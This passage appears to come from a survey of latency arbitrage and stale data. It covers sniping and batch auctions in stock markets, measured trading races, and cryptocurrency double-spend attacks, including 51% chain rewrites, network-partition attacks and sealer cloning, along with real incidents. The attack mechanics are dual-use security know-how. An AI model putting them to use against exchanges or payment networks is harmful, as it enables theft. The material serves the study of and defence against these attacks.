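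Budish, Cramton and Shim blame sniping on the exchange's rules. In a letter to the same regulator (2013), they wrote that continuous markets are designed as if computers and communications were infinitely fast. They propose frequent batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange collects orders without showing them to anyone. At the end of each interval, it finds the price at which supply meets demand, and all trades happen at that price.

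Trading only at the end of each interval protects a market maker that is slightly slower than its rivals. If news comes out midway through an interval, the market maker still has time to cancel its quotes before the trades happen. Suppose its rivals are 0.1 milliseconds faster and each interval lasts 100 milliseconds. Only news from one 0.1-millisecond stretch near the end of the interval reaches the rivals in time but not the market maker, which is one piece of news in a thousand.

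Even then, the snipers have to compete on price. If four of them want the share offered at $100.01 but worth $100.11, demand exceeds supply at every price below $100.11. The auction price rises to $100.11, and the market maker sells the share for what it is worth.

Wah and Wellman also simulated batch auctions and found that they ended latency arbitrage and produced much larger total gains. An auction that collected all four orders in the earlier example would match the buyer at 110 with the seller at 90. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues left the auctions out of their replication, so this result still rests on the original simulation.

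Snipers compete on price only when several of them reach the same auction. Haas, Khapko and Zoican (2020), in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions*, model fast traders who race to trade on stale quotes and show that very frequent auctions make it more likely that only one arrives in time, with no rival to bid up the price. Longer intervals between auctions and faster traders both increase competition, because they bring more snipers into the same auction.

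The case for auctions is also weaker when some investors have private information. *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* confirms that investors face lower markups in auctions than in continuous trading when nobody has private information, but finds that this no longer holds when some investors do. Firms that quote prices can then charge a markup and make a profit even under perfect competition.

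A batch auction on one exchange needs only that exchange's clock. Traders don't have to agree on the time, but the auction interval must be long compared with the differences in their delays. Two exchanges that hold separate auctions must also coordinate their closing times. If the result of one auction can reach the other exchange before its auction closes, a fast trader can use the first price to trade at the second. To prevent this, the closing times must differ by less than the time light takes to travel between the exchanges. Wah and colleagues advise against picking the closing times at random, since a faster trader would then be more likely to get an order in before the auction closed.

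### Orders that execute at the same time

*On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage* (Kuhle, 2019) proposes keeping continuous trading and giving investors a new kind of order to address a problem with splitting large orders between exchanges. An investor who wants to buy a large amount of something that trades in both New York and Chicago can split the order to keep the price from rising too far in either city. But if the New York order arrives first, a fast trader can see the price rise there, infer that another order is on its way to Chicago, buy in Chicago ahead of it and resell to the investor at a higher price.

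Cohen and Szpruch analyze the profit from this kind of front-running in a single order book. Suppose 100 shares are on sale at each of $100.01, $100.02 and $100.03, and a slow trader is about to buy 300. A fast trader that knows this can buy all 300 and offer them again at $100.03. It gains 2 cents on each of the first 100 shares and 1 cent on each of the next 100, or $3 in all. If it bought more than 300, it would be left holding shares that the slow trader doesn't want, so the size of the slow trader's order limits the profit.

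That limit depends on Cohen and Szpruch's explicit assumption that the fast trader can't cause the slow trader to place orders. They acknowledge that the fast trader might be able to do this to an algorithm with predictable reactions, and that the profits could then be unrealistically large. Someone could exploit part of a distributed agent in the same way if that part traded by a fixed rule that outsiders could trigger.

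Under Kuhle's proposal, each order carries an execution time *T*. An exchange that receives the order before *T* keeps it secret until *T*, and an exchange that receives it after *T* executes it immediately.

Kuhle tests the idea on an investor in Albany, New York. Messages from there take an average of 51 milliseconds to reach New York City (standard deviation 28) and 103 milliseconds to reach Chicago (standard deviation 25.7). A fast trader can send a message between the two cities in about 4 milliseconds. If the investor sends orders to both cities at once, they arrive within 4 milliseconds of each other only about 4 percent of the time.

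Kuhle shows that delaying the New York order to compensate doesn't lead to simultaneous trades. Chicago is the larger market, so the investor buys more there and loses more if a fast trader gets there first. The cheapest policy is to make it very likely that the Chicago order arrives first. About 98 percent of trades then show up first in Chicago, and only 1 percent are simultaneous.

Kuhle calculates that, with the new order type, setting *T* to 150 milliseconds makes over 99 percent of trades simultaneous. (If the delays follow a normal distribution with these averages and deviations, the figure is nearer 98 percent, and setting *T* to 160 milliseconds would raise it to 99.) The investor waits about 47 milliseconds longer than the average message takes to reach Chicago.

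Executing orders on two exchanges at the same moment resembles Attiya and Welch's method for changing every copy of a record at once. Both need synchronized clocks and an upper limit on delay that messages rarely exceed. Kuhle notes that European rules already require clocks used for high-frequency trading to be accurate to 0.1 milliseconds. Two exchanges would therefore execute the orders at most 0.2 milliseconds apart, far less than the 4 milliseconds a fast trader needs.

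The proposal protects someone who trades in two places at once, but not a market maker whose quote has gone stale because of outside news. Kuhle's model has no such news. Prices in the two cities differ only because large orders arrive at different times, so synchronizing the orders removes the differences. A synchronized order would help the agent when it wants to buy in both East and West, but West's price would still be out of date after a change in East.

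### The best place between two exchanges

Exchanges can't shorten the distance between them by changing their rules. In *Relativistic Statistical Arbitrage* (2010), Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer asked where a trader should be if the speed of light is the only limit on communication speed. Statistical arbitrage is a bet that two prices that usually move together will converge again after drifting apart. The trader needs to know both prices and place orders in both markets.

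Suppose the exchanges are a distance *d* apart and the trader is at a distance *x* from the first, on the line between them. A price from the first exchange takes *x*/*c* to reach the trader, and an order takes as long to go back. When the order arrives, the price behind it is 2*x*/*c* old. For the second exchange the figure is 2(*d* − *x*)/*c*. For Chicago and New York, which are almost 4 milliseconds apart at the speed of light, this gives approximately:

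| Trader's location | Age of Chicago price | Age of New York price |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 0 ms | 8 ms |
| Midpoint | 4 ms | 4 ms |
| New York | 8 ms | 0 ms |

The two ages always add up to 2*d*/*c*, so moving closer to one exchange makes the trader's information about the other older. If both prices move equally fast, the midpoint is a natural choice, but if one moves faster, the trader should be nearer to that exchange. Wissner-Gross and Freer mapped such points, many of them in the ocean, for every pair of 52 major exchanges, weighting each midpoint by how quickly securities change hands at either end.

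A trader midway between East and West would detect a difference in their prices in half the time either office takes to hear from the other. But its order could reach West no earlier than a message sent directly from East at the speed of light. If the two arrived together, the result would depend on which one West processed first, as it does for the market maker's cancellation. Unlike the market maker, West could choose to read East's messages first.

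Wissner-Gross and Freer also consider a chain of these intermediate points, with local securities traded at each one. They find that arbitrage along the chain can effectively slow or even stop the spread of information that anyone can still profit from, although the signals travel at the speed of light.

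## Measurements of latency arbitrage on stock exchanges

The models of sniping predict that when news arrives, several fast firms will send an exchange competing messages about the same stale quote. Hardly any of this competition appears in an exchange's public data. If two firms try to buy a stale offer and one succeeds, the data show one ordinary trade, because the loser's order did not change the order book. A market maker's cancellation that arrives too late is also missing from the data.

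### Races on the London Stock Exchange

The exchange sends each loser an error message, and *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used these messages to find the races. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of the 350 largest listed companies (the FTSE 350). The data cover 43 trading days between August 17 and October 16, 2015, and contain about 2.2 billion messages. A single clock at the edge of the exchange's network timestamped them all, so their arrival times can be compared to the nearest microsecond (a millionth of a second).

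Aquilina and colleagues count a group of messages as a race if it meets four conditions:

- At least two traders act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- At least one of them tries to trade against the quote. The others may try to trade against it too, or to cancel it.
- At least one message succeeds and at least one fails.
- The messages arrive so close together that the second sender can't be reacting to the first.

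The time limit in the last condition depends on how quickly a firm can respond to a message. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result, and the fastest firm needed another 29 microseconds to respond. A second message that arrives less than 179 microseconds after the first therefore can't be a reply to it, so in Lamport's terms the two messages are concurrent. Aquilina and colleagues calculate this limit separately for each race and cap it at 500 microseconds.

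The average share in the FTSE 100, the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random at the same average rate, fewer than four pairs a day would have fallen within 500 microseconds of each other. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races took up 0.043 seconds of a FTSE 100 share's trading day but accounted for 22 percent of its trading by value, compared with 21 percent for all 350 companies.

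Six firms accounted for 82 percent of the wins and 87 percent of the losses. Traders taking the quote won about 90 percent of the races, and traders canceling it won the rest. Market makers therefore did worse than in the model of equally fast firms, where a market maker racing two snipers would cancel first a third of the time. One reason is that many of them rarely tried to cancel in time. Firms outside the top six had posted 58 percent of the quotes that others took in races, but they tried to cancel in time only about 8 percent of the time, against 35 percent for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the exchange notifies slower firms that their quotes have been taken before those firms work out that the quotes are stale.

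The average gain per race was only about half a tick (the smallest step by which a price can move), or £1.85. This was measured by comparing the price in the race with the midpoint between the best bid and ask 10 seconds later. In 29 percent of races, the winner had lost money by then. Sniping is therefore a favorable bet, but it doesn't guarantee a profit as a Dutch book or a money pump does.

The small gains from about 71,000 races a day add up to £132,000. That is 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading in these shares, a cost of 42 pence for every £10,000 traded. The same total is 0.53 basis points of trading outside races.

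The firms that posted the quotes did not go broke. Their results, again measured 10 seconds after each trade, were:

| | Share of trading | Quoting firms' average result, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Outside races | 79% | +0.24 |
| In races | 21% | −1.83 |
| All trading | 100% | −0.21 |

The total is slightly positive if the comparison is made after one second instead of 10. Both totals are close to the break-even that Budish, Cramton and Shim's model predicts, with ordinary customers paying for the sniping through the spread. Outside races, customers paid a little over 3 basis points per trade. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that removing the races would cut this cost by about 17 percent (roughly 0.53 divided by 3.2), assuming that competition would make market makers pass on the whole saving.

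### From London to $5 billion a year

How large these figures are depends on how far apart two messages can be and still count as racing. Aquilina and colleagues repeated the analysis with fixed limits:

| Longest gap allowed | Share of trading in races | Cost, in basis points of all trading | Possible cut in trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Main method | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
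| 500 microseconds | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

A wider limit captures races between firms with slower equipment, but it also includes some traders who had time to see what the first trader did.

Multiplying 0.42 basis points by the value of shares traded on the world's exchanges in 2018, roughly $114 trillion, gives a worldwide estimate of $4.8 billion. The estimate is $2.3 billion with the lowest cost in the table and $8.4 billion with the highest. The same method gives $6.5 billion for 2020, when the pandemic made trading unusually heavy.

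About 58 percent of the $4.8 billion comes from three American exchange groups, and only about 2.5 percent from the group that owns the London exchange. Most of the total therefore depends on the assumption that American shares are sniped at the British rate. They might well be sniped more, since they trade in more places and alongside more funds and futures that track them, but Aquilina and colleagues don't adjust for this. Some exchanges also include their opening and closing auctions in the trading figures, which makes the estimate too high. The estimate leaves out dark pools (private venues that don't display their orders), which makes it too low, and it also excludes futures, currencies and bonds. A second calculation, based on worldwide spreads in January 2020, gives about $6 billion, but it isn't an independent check because it uses the same 17 percent from London.

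The data are also 11 years old. The cost stayed between 0.31 and 0.54 basis points on every day of the sample, but that is little evidence of how it has changed since. Newer public data can't settle this. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds orders reaching the Chicago futures exchange CME within microseconds of each other and considers races the leading explanation, but the exchange's public feed omits the failed attempts that would confirm it. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) finds that orders often follow the previous event by about 29 microseconds, roughly the time a fast firm needs to receive the exchange's message and respond, but its data also omit the failed attempts. The evidence seems to support a cost of billions of dollars a year, though the specific figure of $5 billion is much less certain.

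These races all take place on one exchange, where the quote exists in a single copy and the news that makes it stale is public. That news often comes from elsewhere, such as a change in the price of futures in Chicago; the share's own best price had moved in the preceding 100 microseconds in only about 14 percent of races. The London figures therefore measure how much a firm loses when its quote lags behind the news, not how much someone can make when two places hold different copies of the same price, as the two offices do.

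### Two copies of the same price

The delayed public price feed in the United States, which Wah and Wellman simulated, is a natural test of the two-copy case. Regulators treat the best prices on that feed as the official National Best Bid and Offer, but firms with direct feeds see price changes sooner.

Fortune's *Make $377,000 trading Apple in one day* (2013) reported a calculation by the economist Terrence Hendershott, in which a trader made that much in theoretical profits from latency arbitrage in one stock. The academic study *How Slow Is the NBBO?* (Ding, Hanna and Hendershott, 2014) compared the feeds at one data center and found that they disagreed several times a second for very active stocks, usually for one or two milliseconds. It concludes that this costs little to people who trade infrequently. It estimated that latency arbitrage in Apple was worth at most $32,000 for a day of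 trading, and even that assumed that every off-exchange trade took place while the feeds disagreed.

Bartlett and McCrary (2019), in *How rigged are stock markets?*, could check that assumption because regulators had begun to require more precise timestamps. They studied the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index from August 2015 to June 2016, a period that includes the nine weeks of the London data. On average, a new quote took 1,128 microseconds to get from an exchange into the public feed. According to *Engineered Simultaneity* (Borrill, 2026), light takes 186 microseconds to travel between the two American exchange sites that are farthest apart, both in New Jersey. Most of the delay therefore came from equipment and routing, and operators have since reduced it.

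For each trade at the public feed's price, Bartlett and McCrary calculated what the best price would have been with no delay. The two prices matched in 97 percent of these trades, weighted by size. When they differed, the trader accepting a quote usually gained from the old price. A run of buy orders pushes the price up, and a buyer who arrives late in the run still gets the earlier, lower price.

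A sniper who took every stale quote worth taking would have made $14.4 million on $3.7 trillion of trading, before the cost of the second trade needed to realize the profit. That is about 0.04 basis points, less than a tenth of the London figure. When Bartlett and McCrary looked for pairs of trades that locked in a profit immediately, they found only about $264,000 in profit. They estimated that snipers could make at most roughly $230 million to $300 million a year this way across the whole American market.

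They also compare the $14.4 million with $37 billion that market makers could have earned from the spread on the same trades, but the second figure seems to be a mistake. A spread of one cent a share yields $37 billion on $3.7 trillion of trading only if a share costs a dollar. At $50 a share, it yields $740 million. This is still about 50 times what the sniper could make, so the conclusion still holds.

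Tivnan, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020), in *Fragmentation and inefficiencies in US equity markets*, reached a larger figure for the same 30 companies in 2016. They recorded both feeds at one data center and counted more than 120 million disagreements, a little over half of which lasted long enough for a well-equipped trader to exploit. They put the cost at $160 million, the sum of $122 million of price differences in one direction and $38 million in the other. The net difference is $84 million. Many of the people who got the better price presumably did so by luck, so neither the sum nor the net difference measures arbitrageurs' profits.

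Tivnan and colleagues found that about 22 percent of trades took place while the feeds disagreed, although an earlier analysis by Phil Mackintosh, which they cite, found that the feeds agreed for more than 99.9 percent of the day. London's races are also bunched in time. A price change makes some copies of the price stale and also makes people want to trade, so a part of an agent that is out of date for a tiny fraction of the time may still do a large fraction of its business then.

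In a discussion below the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A Response to Dolgopolov's Critique of "How Rigged Are Stock Markets?"* (2017), Bartlett and McCrary's critic Stanislav Dolgopolov suggested that the gap between the feeds might matter mainly as a trigger for trading algorithms that exploit much longer delays. Bartlett and McCrary themselves warn that their result covers only one kind of sniping and excludes, for example, the sniping of New York quotes that go stale when futures move in Chicago.

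Dark pools come closest to the example of the two offices, because many of them copy their prices from an exchange. Bartlett and McCrary describe an investor whose order waits in a dark pool to buy at $161.13, the midpoint of the official best prices of $161.11 and $161.15. The best asking price on the exchanges then drops to $161.12, but the dark pool hasn't received the update. A fast trader sells to the investor at $161.13, buys on the exchange at $161.12 and keeps a cent per share. The trader doesn't need to predict the next price change, because both trades are available at once.

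Aquilina, Foley and colleagues (2023), in *Sharks in the dark*, studied latency arbitrage in British dark pools using regulatory data that identify the traders. They found a substantial amount of trading at stale prices, which was very costly to traders whose orders were waiting. High-frequency firms often traded against those orders and almost never left their own orders waiting. According to Borrill, the fast firms were on the profitable side of 96 to 99 percent of the trades at stale prices.

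That is much closer to a sure profit than the London races, where 29 percent of winners were losing money after 10 seconds. An earlier study of the same dark pools put the potential profit at about £4.2 million a year, far less than the roughly £60 million from races on British exchanges.

### Rain and speed bumps

These studies measure what snipers gain, but they can't show directly what would happen to everyone else if sniping became harder. To learn that, economists have looked for events that suddenly changed the value of speed.

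Bad weather is one such occasion. The fastest firms send news between Chicago and New York by microwave, which travels through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum. By Borrill's figures, light covers that distance in just under 4 milliseconds in a vacuum but takes 5.9 in glass fiber. Rain and snow disrupt the microwave links and force the firms back onto cables. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) found in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* that adverse selection and trading costs fell during these disruptions.

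Rain delays the fastest firms most, which reduces their lead over everyone else, even though it also makes news arrive later and keeps quotes in New York stale for longer. A two-millisecond window of stale quotes does more harm when one group of traders has the only fast line than a long window does when nobody can act inside it.

Exchanges have also slowed trading down deliberately. On July 24, 2017, NYSE Amex added a speed bump that delayed messages by a total of 700 microseconds on the way in and out. Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam (2024) found that spreads widened and liquidity fell, whereas spreads should have narrowed if the rain result carried over.

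Public data don't show which trades involve high-frequency firms, so Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, trained a machine-learning model on Nasdaq data from 2009 that do. The model learned to estimate, from public information about a share's trading day, how much of the trading came from high-frequency firms accepting other people's quotes and how much came from those firms having their own quotes accepted. They then applied it to 8,314 American shares from 2010 to 2023.

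After the speed bump was introduced, the first quantity fell by 2.8 percent and the second by 4.6 percent for shares listed on Amex, compared with shares listed elsewhere. The bump therefore discouraged fast market makers more than it discouraged the firms trading against them. A plausible reason is that a delay that holds up cancellations for as long as snipers' orders gives the market maker no head start, and also slows its quote updates after news from outside.

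The estimates include all fast trading against quotes, not just sniping, and they cover each share's trading on every exchange, so a change on one exchange affects them less. But they do vary with sniping opportunities as expected. For 120 shares, Ibikunle and colleagues counted an average of 68 times per share per day when the midpoint jumped more than a cent past the previous best quote, which would have left that quote open to a sniper. On days with many more of these jumps, fast firms accepted slightly more quotes and supplied slightly fewer.

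Randomness worked better in the dark pools. *Sharks in the dark* reports that unpredictable execution times countered latency arbitrage there. A trader who sees that the pool's price is stale can still send an order, but can't be sure it will execute before the price updates. The Full FX's *Dark Pools "Uniquely Susceptible to Latency Arbitrage"*, a trade-press account of the study, adds that random timing and batch auctions each reduced the cost of leaving orders in the pool.

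Protecting quotes can also frustrate people who want to trade with them. Nasdaq has accused its rival IEX, an exchange built around a speed bump, of letting quotes "fade" before customers reach them, because only 25 percent of the shares in one of IEX's protected order types traded. IEX's *How do you measure a fill* rejects the comparison with the near-complete fills Nasdaq expects elsewhere, because the 25 percent describes orders waiting on the exchange. Both companies have money at stake, but the concern is reasonable, because a quote that disappears whenever someone tries to trade with it is of little use to an honest customer.

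### Harm to investors or the price of fast news

Aquilina and colleagues open with the writer Michael Lewis's claim that the market is "rigged" and a high-frequency trading lobbyist's reply that widespread latency arbitrage is a "myth", and they find some truth in both. Half a basis point is too small for ordinary households saving for retirement to worry about. But a 17 percent cut in trading costs would matter to large investors, and a handful of firms earn enough from the current system to want to keep it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of the field, takes the problem seriously and calls the speed race a first-order feature of continuous markets.

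The $5 billion is mostly a transfer from the traders who post quotes, and the customers who pay wider spreads as a result, to the firms that win races. Society loses what those firms spend on being a few microseconds faster, plus the value of any trades that the wider spreads prevent. If competition works as Budish, Cramton and Shim's model assumes, the firms spend most of the money on speed.

The main counterargument, from Borrill, is that the $5 billion is what the market pays to have one price for a share that trades in several places. Somebody has to bring the prices together, and arbitrageurs do this. Borrill doesn't conclude that the present system is a good one. He asks who should pay, and whether they should know the cost in advance or lose the money to whoever is fastest, and he lists batch auctions among the possible remedies.

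The argument is stronger for trading between exchanges than for the London races on which the $5 billion estimate is based. Those races had about three participants on average, all responding to the same news, and the first loser was typically less than 50 microseconds behind the winner. If the winner had not traded, another participant would have corrected the price almost as soon. A market maker can also remove a stale price by cancelling its quote, in which case nobody loses money. Investors probably gain little from having the correction arrive 50 microseconds earlier.

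Fast reactions may make prices less informative in another respect. Someone has to discover news before anyone can race to trade on it, and people who do slow research earn less if fast traders detect their orders and get ahead of them. Ibikunle and colleagues measured how much of a share's price movement around an earnings announcement had already happened in the preceding weeks, which indicates how much investors had found out for themselves. Where fast firms accepted more quotes (by one standard deviation), investors had found out 18 percent less and spreads were 38 percent wider. Where fast firms supplied more quotes, investors had found out 9 percent more and spreads were 28 percent narrower.

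Ibikunle and colleagues caution against reading these estimates as precise causal effects, because the method assumes that a share's price affects the outcome only through high-frequency trading, which nobody can test directly. However, the signs of the estimates were stable from 2010 to 2023, which suggests that "high-frequency trading" is too broad a category for either side of the debate to judge as a whole. The same fast connection lets one firm keep its quotes up to date and another trade against slower firms' outdated quotes.

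## Case reports of double spending and double withdrawal

A stale balance can cost far more than the fraction of a cent per share that a trader usually loses to a stale price, because anyone who spends the same money twice gets the full amount each time. Thieves have done this to a bank and several currency exchanges. Many of the documented cases involve Bitcoin and similar digital currencies, which have no central bank to check each payment.

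Many computers, called nodes, each keep a copy of Bitcoin's record. To pay someone, a user signs a transaction, and the nodes pass it from neighbor to neighbor. Some nodes, called miners, collect new transactions into a block and compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. About every 10 minutes, a miner solves the puzzle and adds its block to the end of the chain. A transaction gets its first confirmation when it enters a block and another with each later block. If the chain splits into branches, nodes follow the longest one.

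People use "double spending" for two mechanisms. In a race, the payer sends one transaction to a shop and another that spends the same coins to most of the network, relying on the time transactions take to spread. In a rewrite, the payer waits until everyone has accepted the payment and then publishes a longer branch of the chain that leaves it out. This takes a lot of computing power.

Only the race exploits stale state. During the race, the shop has one transaction and the miners have the other, so they would see the conflict at once if they shared their information. In a rewrite, no honest node has seen the longer branch until the attacker publishes it, so neither sharing information nor faster connections between honest nodes would help.

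### Racing two payments through the network

Karame, Androulaki and Čapkun (2012), in *Double-Spending Fast Payments in Bitcoin*, measured an average of 9 minutes and 54 seconds between blocks, but 36 percent of blocks took between 10 and 40 minutes. Bitcoin's developers encouraged shops whose customers can't wait that long, such as those selling lunch, to accept a payment as soon as it reached them, without any confirmations. A transaction usually takes less than three seconds to travel between two nodes.

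Karame and colleagues tested whether a shop could safely accept a payment before it was in a block by attacking themselves on the real Bitcoin network. They ran 10 nodes on four continents and played both the customer and the shop, so nobody else could lose money. The customer's node connected directly to the shop's node and sent it a payment. It also sent one or two helper nodes elsewhere a conflicting transaction that returned the same coins to the customer. Each helper passed this transaction on to at least 125 neighbors. Nodes keep whichever transaction reaches them first and ignore the other. An attempt succeeded if the shop's node accepted the payment but a miner put the conflicting transaction into a block.

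They made about 500 attempts with a total of 20 bitcoins. They varied the shop's location and number of connections, the number of helpers and the timing, and tried each combination 10 times. Some of the results were:

| Shop's connections | Helpers | When the conflicting transaction was sent | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | At the same time | 100% |
| 40 | 1 | At the same time | 90% |
| 40 | 1 | 1 second earlier | 100% |
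| 125 | 2 | At the same time | 100% |
| 125 | 2 | 1 second later | 100% |

The customer did worst with a single helper that had about as many connections as the shop. The two transactions then spread equally fast, and about half the attempts succeeded.

Waiting a few seconds to watch for a conflicting transaction doesn't always protect the shop. When the customer sent both transactions at once, a node that received both had them after about 3.4 seconds on average. But a node that already has the shop's payment doesn't pass on the conflicting transaction, so if all the shop's neighbors receive the payment first, none of them will send the shop the conflicting one. When a shop in South America had eight connections and four helpers sent the conflicting transaction three seconds late, 13 percent of the attempts succeeded without the shop ever receiving that transaction. A shop with more than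 100 connections nearly always received it.

Waiting out the staleness window therefore protects a part only if the other parts forward news of the conflict. Karame and colleagues proposed that nodes forward conflicting transactions as a warning, and built a version of the software that did so. In the versions they attacked, a node logged an error when it received a conflicting transaction but didn't show the error to the shopkeeper.

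### Rewriting the chain

Waiting for confirmations protects a shop from the race attack, but an attacker can still reverse the payment by replacing part of the chain. The attacker pays the shop, secretly builds a branch without the payment, and publishes it if it gets longer than the public chain. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that introduced the currency, Nakamoto calculated how likely this is to work.

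Let *q* be the attacker's share of the computing power, *p* = 1 − *q* the honest miners' share, and *z* the number of confirmations the shop waits for. In the time the honest miners need on average to find *z* blocks, the attacker finds an average of

*λ* = *zq*/*p*

If the attacker has found *k* blocks, they are *z* − *k* blocks behind. Their chance of ever catching up from there is (*q*/*p*)^(*z* − *k*), as long as *q* is less than a half. Nakamoto gave *k* a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counting random events that occur at a steady rate. The attacker's chance of success is then

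*P* = 1 − Σ (*λ*^*k* *e*^(−*λ*) / *k*!) × (1 − (*q*/*p*)^(*z* − *k*))

where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *k* = *z* − 1.

Suppose the attacker has 10 percent of the computing power, so *q*/*p* = 1/9. If the shop waits for one confirmation, *λ* is also 1/9 and the sum has a single term:

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−1/9) × (1 − 1/9) ≈ 1 − 0.8948 × 0.8889 ≈ 0.205

The attacker would succeed about one time in five. With five confirmations, the same formula gives a success probability of 0.0009.

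That second figure is too low. Nakamoto assumed that the honest miners take exactly the average time to find their *z* blocks, but they are sometimes slow, which gives the attacker longer to work in secret. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2017), in *Double Spend Races*, allow for this and get the following chances:

| Attacker's share | Confirmations | Nakamoto's formula | Exact chance |
|---|---|---|---|
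| 10% | 1 | 20.5% | 20.0% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.09% | 0.18% |
| 30% | 5 | 17.7% | 19.8% |
| 30% | 10 | 4.2% | 6.5% |

When *z* is large, each further confirmation multiplies the exact chance by about 4*pq*. This factor is 0.36 for an attacker with 10 percent of the power, so the risk soon becomes tiny, but it is 0.99 for one with 45 percent. Against the stronger attacker, a shop would need 539 confirmations to push the risk below one in a thousand, which would take almost four days at the network's normal rate. Slow confirmations are a reason for the shop to wait for more, and a calculator from Bitcoin Optech takes into account how long they took.

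An attacker with more than half of the computing power eventually catches up, however many confirmations the shop waits for. Extra confirmations only make the attack longer and more expensive. Hardly anyone could afford this attack on Bitcoin, but smaller currencies have far less computing power to exceed.

In May 2018 an attacker repeatedly deposited coins of Bitcoin Gold, an offshoot of Bitcoin, at currency exchanges, traded them for another currency, withdrew the proceeds, and then published a longer branch of the blockchain that omitted the deposits. The attacker is said to have rented the computing power from an online marketplace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto Spat Sees BTG Delisted from Exchange After Attack*.

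Some exchanges had been accepting deposits after fewer than five confirmations. Security Affairs' *Bitcoin Gold hit by double-spend attack, exchanges lose over $18 million* quotes an advisory in which Bitcoin Gold's developers said the exchanges' countermeasures, such as asking for more confirmations, seemed to have deterred the attacker for the time being.

The attacks on Bitcoin Gold and on another small currency, Ethereum Classic, had these reported totals:

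| Attack | Coins spent twice | Value at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold, May 2018 | Up to 388,000 | Up to $18 million |
| Ethereum Classic, January 2019 | 219,500 | $1.1 million |
| Bitcoin Gold, January 2020 | 7,167 | $72,000 |

The $18 million is the least certain of these figures. An analysis quoted by Fortune (2018) reached it by assuming that all 76 suspicious transactions belonged to the attack. At least some of the loss was real, because the exchange Bittrex asked the Bitcoin Gold developers to compensate it for the theft of 12,000 coins. The developers refused, saying they had given the exchanges plenty of warning, and Bittrex delisted the currency. Bitcoinist reported that other exchanges accepted their losses as a cost of doing business. The figures for 2020 come from an analysis by James Lovejoy of the MIT Bitcoin Club, summarized in *Bitcoin Gold Suffers 51% Attack, $72,000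 in BTG Double Spend* (Shome, 2020). Lovejoy found two long rewrites, each containing a double spend.

The exchange Coinbase detected the Ethereum Classic attack on January 5, 2019, when a new branch replaced more than 100 blocks of the chain, the figure given in ITPro's *Coinbase halts trading of Ethereum Classic after attack*. Coinbase immediately stopped handling payments in the currency. ESJ's *Coinbase, Bitfly Say Reorganizations Detected on Ethereum Classic's Blockchain; ETC Devs Deny Claim* (2019) reports that the currency's developers at first denied it was under attack. Coinbase later found more rewrites of the chain, and its count of double-spent coins rose from 88,500 to 219,500, the latter figure reported in FinTech Futures' *Ethereum Classic trading frozen due to double spend drama* (2019).

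It is less clear who lost money. Crowdfund Insider's *Coinbase Reports Foiled Double Spend Attack via Ethereum Classic* says that Coinbase stopped the attack before anyone could steal funds. The $1.1 million is therefore the value of the coins the attackers took back, and the victims' losses may have been smaller.

A short rewrite is even weaker evidence of theft, since branches form by accident whenever two miners find blocks at nearly the same time. In January 2021 one such accident replaced a Bitcoin payment that already had a confirmation. The developer Peter Todd noted that the sum was about $20 and that someone seemed to have been moving money between their own wallets. He still called it a double spend, and warned that one confirmation is no guarantee. Someone objected in a reply that the term should require a defrauded merchant. The objection seems right for the question of whether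 an agent can lose money, because a thief needs a recipient who has handed over something of value before the payment disappears.

### Using delay in place of computing power

The two mechanisms can also work together. In *Double-Spending Risk Quantification in Private, Consortium and Public Ethereum Blockchains*, Ekparinya, Gramoli and Jourjon (2018) built a small copy of the Ethereum network, which at that time relied on miners as Bitcoin does. Ten virtual machines had the same shares of computing power as Ethereum's ten largest mining groups. One of them acted as the attacker and blocked messages between two parts of the network for seven minutes. Meanwhile, the attacker made a payment in one part and helped the other part build a longer branch that left out the payment.

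The researchers found that an attacker with 27 percent of the computing power reversed a payment with 12 confirmations in 76 percent of attempts. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's formula gives the same attacker only about a 2 percent chance of success without the delay. Confirmations normally show that most of the computing power has accepted a payment, but here they came from only one side of a broken connection.

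Ekparinya and colleagues concluded that this attack would be almost impossible on the public Ethereum network. Large mining groups had servers in several countries, miners who lost one server would connect to another, and many of the networks they used had direct links that the attack could not divert. The attack was easy on a private network inside a company or a group of banks, which had none of these protections.

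Many private networks replace miners with a fixed group of known computers, called sealers, that take turns adding blocks. A payment becomes final when more than half of the sealers have signed blocks on top of it. *The Attack of the Clones Against Proof-of-Authority* (Ekparinya, Gramoli and Jourjon, 2019) describes an attack in which one dishonest sealer runs two copies of itself under the same identity and delays messages between two halves of the honest sealers. If there are nine sealers, each half has four honest sealers and one copy. That makes a majority of five, so each half can make a different one of two conflicting payments final. In tests on two systems, the attack always succeeded on one and succeeded in 60 to 100 percent of attempts on the other.

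The remedy is to require more signatures. If there are *n* sealers and at most *t* are dishonest, a payment needs more than (*n* + *t*)/2 signatures. Any two groups of that size have more than *t* members in common, so at least one honest sealer belongs to both and will refuse to sign conflicting payments. With nine sealers, one of them dishonest, a payment needs six signatures. The drawback is that neither half can make any payment final until the connection returns.

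### Copies that follow different rules

Faster messages can't prevent every disagreement between copies, because copies can receive the same transactions and still compute different results from them. *All roads lead to Rome* (Peng and Chen, 2018) sorts double spends by cause and includes a category for this.

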